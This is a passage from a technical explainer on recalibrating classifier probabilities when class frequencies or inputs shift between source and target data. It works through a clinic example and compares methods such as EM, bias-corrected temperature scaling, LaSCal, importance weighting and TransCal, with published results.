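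$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r_{\text{sick}} \\ r_{\text{healthy}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.26 \\ 0.74 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the solution is 0.2 and 1.8, as before. For two classes, the calculation reduces to subtracting the false positive rate from the share of positive predictions and dividing by the gap between the two error profiles: (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 10%.

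The division magnifies sampling noise. With 1,000 target patients, the share of positive predictions has a standard error of 1.4 points, which becomes 2.3 points in the estimated frequency. For a weaker classifier, with 55% sensitivity and 45% false positives, the divisor would be 0.1 and the estimated frequency would have a standard error of about 16 points. Errors in the assumption also distort the estimate. If the clinic's equipment raised the false positive rate to 25%, the share of positive predictions would be 30.5% and the estimated frequency 17.5%.

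Expectation maximisation (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002, uses the outputs themselves and needs no confusion matrix. It starts from the source frequencies and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every target output with the log-ratio formula, using the current estimate of the target frequencies.
2. Average the corrected outputs to get a new estimate.

In the example, step 1 of the first round leaves the outputs unchanged because the starting estimate is the source frequency of 50%, and step 2 returns the naive average of 35.6%. In the second round, correcting the original outputs for a frequency of 35.6% turns 0.8 into 0.69 and 0.2 into 0.12, and the average over all the corrected outputs is 26.9%. The next estimates are 21.7%, 18.5% and 16.3%. The estimate is 11.9% after ten rounds and 10.3% after twenty. It settles at 10%, where the average of the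 corrected outputs equals the frequency used to correct them.

Each round of EM increases the likelihood of the target outputs under the assumed frequencies. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, note that the logarithm of this likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. Other optimisers can find the same maximum faster.

Matrix inversion and EM agree in the example because the classifier has only two possible outputs. With continuous outputs, a confusion matrix based on predicted classes counts 0.51 and 0.99 the same way, while EM uses the difference. In experiments by Garg, Wu and colleagues, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than matrix inversion, depending on the size of the shift. When maximum likelihood used only the information in the confusion matrix, the two methods performed about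 equally well, so the advantage came from the finer outputs.

Ziegler and Czyż's method, also called Unsupervised Recalibration, lies between the two. It divides the outputs into bins that are equally full on the source, and uses source labels to measure how often each class falls in each bin. It then looks for the target frequencies that best explain the number of target cases in each bin. With the two outputs as bins and 1,000 target patients, the log-likelihood of a disease frequency $\pi$ is, up to a constant,

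$$260 \log(0.2 + 0.6\pi) + 740 \log(0.8 - 0.6\pi)$$

which is highest at $\pi = 0.1$. The curve also shows how certain the estimate is. A frequency of 15% makes the counts about nine times less likely than 10% does. With 100 patients and the same proportions, it would make them only 1.25 times less likely. For small samples, Ziegler and Czyż add a penalty that pulls the estimate towards the source frequencies, so a clinic with few patients makes only a small correction.

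On artificial two-class data with 2,000 training examples, Unsupervised Recalibration, EM and an adjusted count based on the confusion matrix performed about equally well when the source was balanced and the target had 5% positives. When the source had 5% positives and the target was balanced, only Unsupervised Recalibration and EM reliably approached the right answer as the target sample grew. A classifier trained on so few positives rarely predicts that class, so counting its predictions gives little information about how common the class is. EM is the better of the two if the operator has no labelled source data left over to measure how outputs are distributed within each class.

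### Why source calibration comes first

EM treats the classifier's outputs as correct source probabilities. Suppose the network were overconfident and gave outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 to the same two groups of patients. EM would converge where $0.95\pi + 0.05(1-\pi) = 0.26$, which gives a disease frequency of 23.3% instead of 10%. The log-ratio formula would turn 0.95 into 0.85, although only 31% of those patients are sick.

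Matrix inversion would still find 10%, because it measures error rates with source labels and does not need the outputs to be probabilities. The final correction treats the outputs as probabilities, so it would wrongly change an output of 0.95 to 0.68 even with the correct frequency. Fitting a temperature on source labels first would restore the outputs to 0.8 and 0.2, and both steps would then work.

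Garg, Wu and colleagues analyse the same kind of two-output classifier. If a balanced source has true accuracy $a$, the classifier states confidence $c$, and a class has target frequency $\pi$, EM's error in that frequency is

$$\left|\frac{(1 - 2\pi)(a - c)}{1 - 2c}\right|$$

as long as the estimate lies between 0 and 1. The error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. With $\pi = 0.1$, $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.95$, it is 13.3 points, as above. More target data would not reduce it.

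A single temperature is often not enough, because temperature scaling cannot correct a bias towards one class. Suppose a network gives an average disease probability of 60% on a source where half the patients are sick. If half the target patients are also sick, EM's first estimate of the disease frequency will still be 60%, and later rounds will raise it further, so the network's bias will appear as a change in the population.

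Bias-corrected temperature scaling, which Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proposed in 2020, adds one constant per class:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}$$

Engineers fit $T$ and the constants $b_k$ by minimising log loss on labelled source examples. At the minimum, the average predicted probability of each class equals its frequency in those examples. EM therefore leaves the source frequencies unchanged on data with the same outputs. After calibration, the operator adds the log frequency ratios to the logits. Alexandari and colleagues found that EM did worse than matrix inversion on an ordinary neural network's outputs, but much better after bias-corrected temperature scaling.

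Low ECE on the source does not guarantee that EM will work. Garg, Wu and colleagues prove that EM converges to the right frequencies if the whole list of probabilities is calibrated and the classes produce sufficiently different outputs. They also show that calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough. The condition on outputs is equivalent to having an invertible confusion matrix, so if a network cannot distinguish two diseases, for example, neither method can determine which has become more common.

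Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, measured the effect of source calibration on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They drew target samples with random class frequencies, some so extreme that a few classes made up nearly all the images. The table shows 1,000 times the mean squared error of the estimated frequency ratios for these samples, with 2,500 labelled source images available for calibration. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and constant.

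| Calibrator fitted on the source | Confusion matrix | EM | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Vector scaling | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Counting predicted classes gave an error of 50.1. Calibration hardly affected the confusion-matrix method, but vector scaling reduced EM's error by a factor of about 16.

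The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' own method. It counts the predicted classes among the most confident target predictions to get a first estimate of the class frequencies. It then goes through the remaining predictions from most to least confident, corrects each with the current estimate, and adds the resulting class to the count. Finally, it corrects all the predictions with the latest estimate and recounts the classes. The method uses only the top class of each corrected prediction, so it needs a weaker form of calibration than EM.

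Zhang and colleagues say their method is consistently better than EM, but their results support this mainly after bias correction. With temperature scaling alone, it was slightly worse than EM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It also needs an accurate classifier, because it assumes that the most confident predictions are nearly all correct. In the disease example, it would start from 26% positive predictions. Correcting for that frequency turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.58, which is still a prediction of disease, so the estimate would stay at 26%.

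Better frequency estimates did not always improve predictions. When Zhang and colleagues applied the log-ratio correction to the samples with the most extreme shifts, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall across classes (the share of each class that the classifier recognises) fell substantially. For milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. Recall fell for the same reason as in the clinic, where the correction raised accuracy by eliminating every prediction of disease.

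### Estimating calibration error without target labels

The frequency ratios also make it possible to estimate how miscalibrated a classifier is on the target. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal* (2024), compare each class's stated probability with an estimate of its true frequency in each bin:

$$\Pr_T(\text{class } k \mid \text{bin } m) \approx \frac{r_k \times \text{share of source examples in class } k \text{ and bin } m}{\text{share of target examples in bin } m}$$

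In the disease example, 40% of source patients are sick and have an output of 0.8. Multiplying by the ratio of 0.2 gives an estimate of 8% for the target patients who are sick and have that output. Since 26% of all target patients have that output, an estimated 8/26, or 31%, of them are sick, which is 49 points below the stated probability. The calculation uses source labels and target outputs, but no target labels.

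LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimises the estimated error over all classes and bins. This does not help in the example, because a temperature can only move 0.8 and 0.2 closer together or further apart, and the correction has to lower both. For the squared error, the best temperature is exactly 1, which leaves both outputs unchanged. LaSCal keeps every predicted class the same, but it cannot make this kind of correction.

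Popordanoska and colleagues tested LaSCal on targets in which every class was equally common. The table gives the squared calibration error, summed over classes, multiplied by 100, and averaged over four networks per dataset. Amazon contains product reviews, and iWildCam contains pictures from wildlife cameras. The baseline EM-BCTS combines EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling.

| Dataset | No correction | Temperature from source labels | EM-BCTS | LaSCal |
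|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal had a lower error than source temperature scaling on all four datasets, but EM-BCTS did better than LaSCal on two of them. LaSCal's large improvement on CIFAR-100 should be treated with caution. Popordanoska and colleagues report that it chose a much higher temperature there than other methods did, and they suspect the optimisation caused this. With 100 classes, a very high temperature pushes every predicted probability towards 1%, which would be calibrated on this balanced target but useless.

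The error estimate may be more useful than the temperature. On microscope images of lymph nodes, it tracked the true calibration error as the ratio of tumour-free to tumour images changed from 5:1 to 1:4, although its variance grew. With 1,000 images it tended to overestimate the error. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that about 4,000 are needed for accuracy, which a small clinic could take years to collect.

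### Tests on insects and medical data

Ziegler and Czyż tested their method with a general-purpose image classifier that had to distinguish beetles from butterflies and moths. They calibrated it for a balanced mix, then applied it to photographs of which only 11% showed beetles, reduced to six sizes. The average output put the beetle frequency at 23% to 27%, while Unsupervised Recalibration gave at most 17%. The correction improved every overall measure they reported:

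| Image size | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 82.6% to 89.3% | 0.126 to 0.091 | 0.399 to 0.357 |
| 200 pixels | 87.9% to 92.6% | 0.087 to 0.055 | 0.286 to 0.184 |

The accuracy at 30 pixels is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "butterfly" would be right 89% of the time. At 200 pixels, the corrected classifier clearly beat that baseline, and the share of its beetle predictions that were right rose from 47% to 76%. But it predicted "beetle" far less often, and the reported figures imply that it recognised only about half of the beetles, compared with roughly 80% before the correction.

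The experiment also departed from pure label shift, because Ziegler and Czyż measured the source distribution of outputs on 200 full-size photographs and then applied the method to shrunken ones, which changed how beetles and butterflies looked. This probably explains part of the remaining error in the beetle frequency. The correction still helped, so the label shift assumption does not have to hold exactly.

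*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau et al., 2023) studied changed class frequencies in 30 medical image classification tasks. Temperature scaling alone did not keep the classifiers calibrated under these changes. Godau and colleagues therefore fitted a temperature and a constant for each class on the source data, weighting each labelled example by its class's frequency ratio.

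The disease example shows why this works. Among 1,000 source patients, 400 sick and 100 healthy people have an output of 0.8. Weights of 0.2 for the sick and 1.8 for the healthy turn these counts into 80 and 180, the same as at the clinic. A calibrator fitted on the weighted patients therefore maps an output of 0.8 to the target probability of 31%.

With this weighting, calibration remained good even when the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Godau and colleagues note that medical imaging researchers have given little attention to changed class frequencies. Their 2023 workflow depends on an estimate of the target frequencies. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) extends the work on the 30 tasks and finds that such estimates can be accurate and reliable without labels from the new site.

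The same weights can correct prediction sets. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, simulated three classes whose frequencies changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Standard prediction sets no longer contained the true class at the chosen rate, but weighting the labelled source examples by the frequency ratios restored that rate. In a second test, on wine quality, estimated ratios did slightly worse than the true ones.

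Two medical studies from 2026 applied the correction to individual classifiers. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 26.1% of development patients had malignant nodules, compared with 47.8% of test patients. For this change, the log-ratio formula raises a malignancy probability of 0.50 to 0.72. Temperature scaling had reduced ECE on the development data but could not make this adjustment. Correcting for the new frequency reduced ECE on the test data, both overall and for malignant cases.

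*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested a publicly released network on MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records. The network predicts twelve heart conditions from electrocardiograms. Its mean predicted probability for a condition differed from the condition's observed frequency by 25.1 percentage points on average. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that 5.1% of patients had, the difference was 35.4 points. Adding the log odds of each condition's frequency in the training data reduced the average difference to 1.4 points, without any local labels.

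This adjustment is the log-ratio correction for outputs that assume half of patients have each condition. It therefore adjusted the network's outputs to the frequencies in its training data, not to those at the hospital. Platt scaling fitted on local labels gave similar results for most conditions, but did better where the hospital's frequencies differed most from those in the training data. The adjustment also could not correct predictions that were too extreme. For thickening of the heart wall, the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate, was 0.79 before and after the adjustment. Local Platt scaling raised it to 1.00.

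### When the target frequency is known

An operator may already know the target frequency from a disease registry or a small random sample of labelled cases. Labels are much more informative about the frequency than the classifier's outputs. In the disease example, 100 labelled patients would give the frequency with a standard error of 3 points, compared with 7.3 points for matrix inversion on 100 unlabelled patients. Matrix inversion would need about 600 unlabelled patients to reach the same precision as the labelled sample.

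Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, recommend learning the shape of the calibrator from plentiful source labels and using target labels only to estimate the frequency ratios. Keeping the squared error of the recalibrated probabilities below $\varepsilon$ then requires a number of target labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ for their method of fitting a flexible calibrator from scratch on the target. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 requires 100 labels instead of 1,000. This reduction depends on label shift, because the method assumes that the outputs within each class have the same distribution in the source and target data.

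Knowing the new class frequencies is not enough to determine the right correction unless the shift is pure label shift. Suppose a registry shows that 10% of the clinic's patients are sick, but the classifier outputs 0.8 for 40% of all patients instead of the expected 26%. The log-ratio formula still turns 0.8 into 0.31 and 0.2 into 0.027, but these probabilities average 13.9% across the patients instead of 10%, so something other than the class frequencies must have changed.

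Several other corrections would match the registry. The operator could multiply both outputs by the same number, or shift both logits equally until the average is 10%. The operator could also preserve the area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.80 on the source. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher output than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half.

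| Correction | Output 0.8 becomes | Output 0.2 becomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio formula | 30.8% | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| Multiply both outputs by 0.227 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Shift both logits equally | 22.3% | 1.8% | 10% |
| Keep the AUC at 0.80 | 23.5% | 1.0% | 10% |

Even with both the registry and the logged outputs, we cannot tell which of the last three is right. The data are also consistent with a probability of 10% for every patient, in which case the classifier would have become useless at this clinic.

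Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, demonstrates the problem with an example from credit risk, where banks often know roughly what share of borrowers will default but not which ones. The default rate was 1% in the source and 5% in the target, and borrowers' scores were distributed very differently in the two populations. Of the eight corrections Tasche compared, seven gave an average probability of default at or very near 5%, while the label-shift formula gave 6.0%. The AUC implied by the corrected probabilities ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, compared with 0.80 in the source.

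Label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. In Tasche's example, the label-shift formula implied an AUC of 0.93, which was further evidence that the assumption was wrong. Tasche favours corrections that match both the known default rate and the source AUC, because an increase in AUC would mean that the classifier had become better at ranking borrowers, and there is no evidence of that. Such corrections also tend to give more cautious estimates of how much capital banks should hold against losses. However, corrections with nearly the same average default probability and AUC gave somewhat different values for a function similar to those used in capital calculations.

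## Correcting for changed inputs

Covariate shift can spoil calibration, as it did with the blurred images, because a network often gives the same confidence to inputs that it classifies with different accuracy. For example, a classifier might give confidence 0.8 to two types of photograph, A and B, but be right on 90% of type A and 60% of type B. If two thirds of the source photographs are type A, it is right on 80% overall, so its confidence is calibrated. If only one third of the target photographs are type A, it is right on 70% overall, and its confidence is 10 percentage points too high.

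Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, produced a stronger version of this effect with simulated points whose label probabilities depended only on their position. They calibrated a small network on the source points, so that 70% to 80% of the points with a predicted probability between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive. When the distribution of points changed, nearly all the points in that band were positive.

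Labelled source examples can correct the error if we weight each one by how much more common its type is in the target. Type A goes from two thirds to one third, so its weight is 0.5. Type B goes from one third to two thirds, so its weight is 2. The weighted source accuracy is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 \times 0.6 = 0.7$$

which is the target accuracy, found without any target labels.

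Calculating the weights requires some way to tell the types apart. If A and B produce identical logits, the source and target logs look the same, and a hospital that stored only logits could not calculate the weights. It would need the photographs or the network's hidden features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the last layer. The last layer often condenses hundreds of these features into one logit per class, so two photographs can have different features but the same logits.

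If the two types had different logits, a flexible calibrator could learn 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other, and it would stay correct for any mix of the two. A single temperature usually cannot fit both, so the weights would still determine which type it fits better.

### Weighted temperature scaling

The same reasoning works for any loss $\ell$ that depends on the input and its label. Covariate shift means that $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both populations, so

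$$\sum_{x,y} P_T(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} P_S(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x,y), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The left side is the average loss on the target. The right side is a weighted average on the source, where labels are available. Importance-weighted temperature scaling therefore chooses the $T$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i} w(x_i) \log p_i(y_i; T)$$

over labelled source examples, where $p_i(y_i; T)$ is the probability of the true class at temperature $T$.

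In the example, the weighted loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.7. With two classes, the gap between the logits has to fall from $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$, so the temperature is about 1.64. This corrects the average confidence, but confidence is now 20 percentage points too low for type A photographs and 10 points too high for type B.

The density ratio $w(x)$ is hard to calculate directly for photographs, because it would require a model of how likely every possible image is. A discriminator avoids this. It is a second classifier that learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. If $g(x)$ is its probability that $x$ came from the source, and it learned from $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

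$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T} \cdot \frac{1 - g(x)}{g(x)}$$

With 300 photographs from each population, 200 source and 100 target photographs are of type A, so an ideal discriminator outputs 2/3 for that type. The weight is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, as before. For type B, the discriminator outputs 1/3, so the weight is 2.

The discriminator has to be calibrated too. If it were overconfident and output 0.8 for type A and 0.2 for type B, the weights would be 0.25 and 4, and the estimated accuracy would be 63% instead of 70%. Park, Bastani and colleagues therefore fit a temperature to the discriminator in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020). This needs no target labels, because the operator knows which population each input came from.

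### Variance and overlap

Large weights make the estimate noisy. When the weights average 1, dividing the number of examples by the average squared weight gives the rough size of an equally informative unweighted sample. In the example, the average squared weight is 1.5, so 1,000 labelled source photographs are about as informative as 667 unweighted ones. If the source were 99% type A and the target 99% type B, each type B photograph would have a weight of 99, and the 1,000 photographs would be only about as informative as 10, because the correction would depend almost entirely on the ten type B photographs in the sample.

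Pampari and Ermon give a bound on this variance that grows with the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In its simplest form, the bound is the average squared weight.

If the source contained no type B photographs, no weighting could recover the accuracy on them. Importance weighting therefore requires overlap, meaning every kind of target input must also occur in the source. Park and colleagues assume that no weight exceeds some limit $U$. Their bound on the calibration error multiplies the discriminator's error by $(1+U)^4$, which is 81 when $U$ is 2 and 14,641 when $U$ is 10. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why a modest error in the discriminator can matter.

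Comparing hidden features instead of raw inputs can increase the overlap between source and target. A retinal photograph from a new camera may differ from every source photograph in its pixels but still have similar features. Domain adaptation methods train a network on labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs to make the two sets of features hard to tell apart. Pampari and Ermon take features from networks trained in this way, or from an ordinary pretrained network. Park and colleagues freeze the classifier and train new layers on top of its features.

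Aligning the features reduces variance but can introduce bias. If alignment removed the difference between types A and B, the discriminator would output 0.5 for every photograph and every weight would be 1. The weights would then correct nothing, although the classifier's accuracy would still be 80% on the source and 70% on the target.

### Three weighted methods from 2020

Park and colleagues choose the temperature that minimises a weighted Brier score. They tested this method on handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of office objects. The table shows the ECE on the target data, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

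| Source to target | No correction | Source temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera photographs to Amazon pictures | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting alone greatly reduced the error on the shift from USPS to MNIST but more than doubled it on the shift from MNIST to SVHN. Handwritten digits hardly overlap with photographs of house numbers, and most of the estimated weights for that shift were close to zero. In the last row, the improvement came from the new layers, since aligned features without weighting gave 21.4. An operator who could not train new layers could use only the methods in the first three columns.

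The results also varied with the random choices made in training. On the shift from MNIST to SVHN, the full method's ECE had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over the ten runs on the same data. Park and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which weighted the same source example very differently from run to run.

Pampari and Ermon weight the log loss and apply it to both temperature scaling and a multiclass version of Platt scaling. They first tested the weighting with known weights on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. When the ratio of the two classes changed from 1:4 to 4:1, a temperature fitted on source data without weights gave an ECE of 0.124. Weighting reduced the ECE to 0.030, compared with 0.027 for a temperature fitted on target labels.

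This experiment changed class frequencies, so it is also an example of label shift. It can count as covariate shift if each photograph has only one possible label. Because the weights came from the labels, the experiment tests the weighted loss but not the discriminator. When Pampari and Ermon added enough noise to the weights, calibration became worse than with no correction.

On 12 transfers between the four image styles in Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in 65 classes, estimated weights reduced the average ECE of Platt scaling from 0.134 to 0.088. They improved temperature scaling on only six transfers, and its average ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.098. Fitting the temperature on target labels gave an average ECE of 0.036, so much better temperatures existed than those fitted with the estimated weights.

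The third method, TransCal (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020, *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*), minimises a weighted ECE and changes the weighting in two ways. The first is to raise every weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the largest weights. In the example, $\lambda = 0.5$ turns the weights 0.5 and 2 into 0.71 and 1.41. After dividing by the total weight, the estimated accuracy is 75%, halfway between the source and target accuracies.

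Wang and colleagues present the power $\lambda$ as a way to reduce bias, because their error bound also grows with the fourth power of the largest weight. But if the original weights are right, shrinking them adds bias, as the example shows. TransCal chooses $\lambda$ and the temperature together to minimise the estimated error. In the example, every $\lambda$ has a temperature that brings the weighted ECE to zero, so this criterion alone cannot identify the right $\lambda$.

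The second change uses control variates, which are quantities with a known average. The weights should average 1 over the source. If they happen to average 1.1 in a sample, the estimated error is probably off in a predictable direction, and TransCal corrects it:

$$u^* = u - \frac{\text{Cov}(u, t)}{\text{Var}(t)}\,(t - \tau)$$

Here $u$ is the original estimate, $t$ is the average weight in the sample and $\tau$ is its known expected value, 1. TransCal then repeats the step with the source accuracy, which should equal the average confidence if the classifier is calibrated on the source.

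Wang and colleagues tested TransCal on networks already trained with domain adaptation. This training had raised accuracy on the target but also increased ECE. The table shows ECE on the target in percent. The column for the weighted Brier score gives the results for Park and colleagues' method.

| Task | No correction | Source temperature | Weighted Brier score | TransCal | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
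| Office-Home, average of nine transfers | 26.8 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 19.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Simulated to real objects | 30.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 |

TransCal had the lowest calibration error of the methods that don't use target labels, but its error was about twice that of a temperature fitted on target labels. Most of its advantage on Office-Home came from the control variates. Without them, its average ECE was 18.6, worse than that of an ordinary source temperature. Without the power $\lambda$, its average ECE was 14.5.

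| | Park and colleagues | Pampari and Ermon | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss it weights | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
| Bias from wrong weights | Calibrates the discriminator | Relies on the estimated weights | Shrinks large weights |
| Variance | Aligns features with new layers | Uses aligned features and rescales weights | Uses aligned features and control variates |
| Overlap | Required | Required | Required |

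### Fitting a temperature to unlabelled target inputs

Other methods avoid density ratios. Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, propose unsupervised temperature scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling uses the label to decide which class's log probability to count for each input. Their method counts every class, with weights in place of the label:

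1. Give the predicted class a weight of 1, and every other class a weight of $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is its probability after rescaling the logits.
2. Choose the rescaling that best fits the weights to the known class frequencies.
3. Keep those weights, and find the temperature that minimises the weighted log loss.

If the rescaled probabilities for two classes are 0.7 and 0.3, the weights are 1 and 0.43, and the weighted loss is lowest at a confidence of 1/1.43 = 0.7. With two classes, step 3 therefore returns the same confidence assumed in step 2, so the accuracy of the result depends entirely on choosing the right rescaling.

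Mozafari and colleagues assume covariate shift, known class frequencies that are the same in source and target, and miscalibration that a single rescaling of the logits would correct. These assumptions do not determine the correct temperature, just as matching logs did not determine the accuracy at the two clinics. For example, a classifier could predict each of two equally common diseases for half the patients, always with confidence 0.9. The correct temperature would be 1 if it were right 90% of the time and about 5.4 if it were right 60% of the time, but the method would return the same temperature in both cases.

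The method nevertheless worked in their tests. Without any shift, it reduced log loss for all 12 combinations of network and dataset, though never by as much as temperature scaling with labels. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, log loss fell from 0.313 to 0.234, compared with 0.207 with labels. On rotated, shifted and noisy images, it achieved a better Brier score than a temperature fitted on source data and came close to one fitted on target labels. These changes didn't alter the class frequencies, so one of the method's main assumptions held by design.

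*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) creates labelled examples by blending pairs of target images. A blend might be 65% of one image and 35% of another, and its label is the class that the network predicts for the image with the larger share. The operator runs the network on the blends and fits a temperature to the results in the usual way, treating these labels as correct. The method needs no source data, but it needs the target images and the ability to run the network on the blends.

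Correct predictions lower the fitted temperature and wrong ones raise it, so two datasets with a similar pattern of right and wrong predictions should need similar temperatures. Hu and colleagues expect the blends to have a similar pattern to the original images because they assume that the boundary between predicted classes runs through regions with few inputs (the cluster assumption). The classifier is then usually right on images far from the boundary, and their blends keep the same prediction. It is more often wrong on images near the boundary, where blending is more likely to change the prediction.

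The method fails when the network is wrong about images far from the boundary. If a new camera made every healthy retina look clearly diseased to the network, it would predict that most of the blends were diseased too. PseudoCal would count those predictions as right and leave the confidence high. Hu and colleagues tested it on networks from ten domain adaptation methods. They report that it had a lower average error than seven existing approaches and helped even when a network was right only 30% of the time. They argue that importance weighting is unreliable under large shifts and when class frequencies change.

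Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, object that weighted methods need hidden features and must be refitted for every new target. They instead corrupt labelled source images at several strengths and fit a temperature for each. For a new target, they use the temperature from the set whose average confidence is closest to the target's. This assumes that sets with the same average confidence need the same correction. In the example with types A and B, the average confidence is 0.8 in both populations, so the method would use the temperature from the uncorrupted images and change nothing.

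### Moreo's comparison

In 2025, Moreo tested dedicated calibrators alongside methods borrowed from two related problems, estimating class frequencies and predicting a classifier's accuracy. An exact solution to any of the three problems has been proven to solve the other two, which suggested that practical methods might also transfer. To turn a borrowed method into a calibrator, Moreo divided the classifier's outputs on the target data into five or six bins, used the method to estimate the share of positives in each bin, and smoothed the estimates into a rising curve.

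All the tasks had two classes, and every test set had 250 examples. Moreo measured a squared form of ECE with 15 bins, multiplied by 100. On this scale, a perfectly calibrated classifier with outputs spread evenly over the bins would score about 1.0 by chance, so small differences between the best methods mean little.

To study covariate shift, Moreo used film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. Moreo trained BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa to classify reviews from one site (the source) as positive or negative, then tested them on mixtures of reviews from that site and another (the target). For each of the six source-target pairs, 100 test sets ranged from all source reviews to all target reviews. Half the reviews in each full collection were positive.

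Overall, none of the dedicated calibrators beat Platt scaling fitted on source data, though TransCal had the best average rank among them. The averages include many test sets with little or no shift, which favours a calibrator fitted on source data. When models trained on Yelp were tested on film reviews, the largest change of topic, Platt scaling did worse, and both TransCal and Park and colleagues' method consistently beat it.

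Three borrowed methods had the lowest errors overall:

- Difference of confidences (DoC) predicts accuracy from how far average confidence differs from its source value.
- Probabilistic classify and count (PCC) estimates the share of positives as the average predicted probability.
- A variant of PCC, called PACC, adjusts that average for the classifier's error rates on the source.

DoC did best, although PCC seemed preferable under the most extreme shift. DoC's success is surprising because Moreo had no labelled target reviews to imitate the shift with, so DoC learned only from random samples of source reviews. PCC's result is harder to interpret because PCC returns the average output in each bin, so as a calibrator it should change the classifier's probabilities very little. It may have done well because the models needed little correction, but Moreo did not include an uncorrected classifier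 to check this against.

For label shift, Moreo used ten tabular datasets of 1,473 to 5,473 examples each and four kinds of classifier, including a small neural network. In each of 100 test sets per dataset, the share of positives was a random number between 0% and 100%. The table shows the average rank of selected methods among the 16 tested, where lower is better.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
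| EM after bias-corrected temperature scaling | 5.48 |
| EM | 5.71 |
| DMCal | 5.77 |
| LaSCal | 7.11 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 7.31 |
| EM after LaSCal | 7.78 |
| PACC | 8.79 |
| TransCal | 8.80 |
| Platt scaling fitted on the source | 9.75 |
| DoC | 9.79 |

The binned versions of borrowed methods did worse here than the best dedicated calibrators, and DoC did slightly worse than Platt scaling. EM did better than LaSCal, but it is only partly a borrowed method, because its inventors designed it to correct probabilities and others later adopted it to estimate class frequencies.

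Like Ziegler and Czyż's method, Moreo's own DMCal bins the outputs and finds the class frequencies that best explain how the target outputs fall into the bins. It then uses the share of positives that these frequencies imply in each bin as the calibrated probability. Moreo considers DMCal worth further study because it was among the best methods under label shift and also did reasonably well on the reviews.

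EM again depended on good source probabilities. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for poor calibration, EM's error on a yeast protein dataset was 35.1, compared with 11.8 for Platt scaling. Running LaSCal first made EM worse on average, probably because LaSCal calibrates for the target instead of the source. Running TransCal first made EM fail badly on the reviews.

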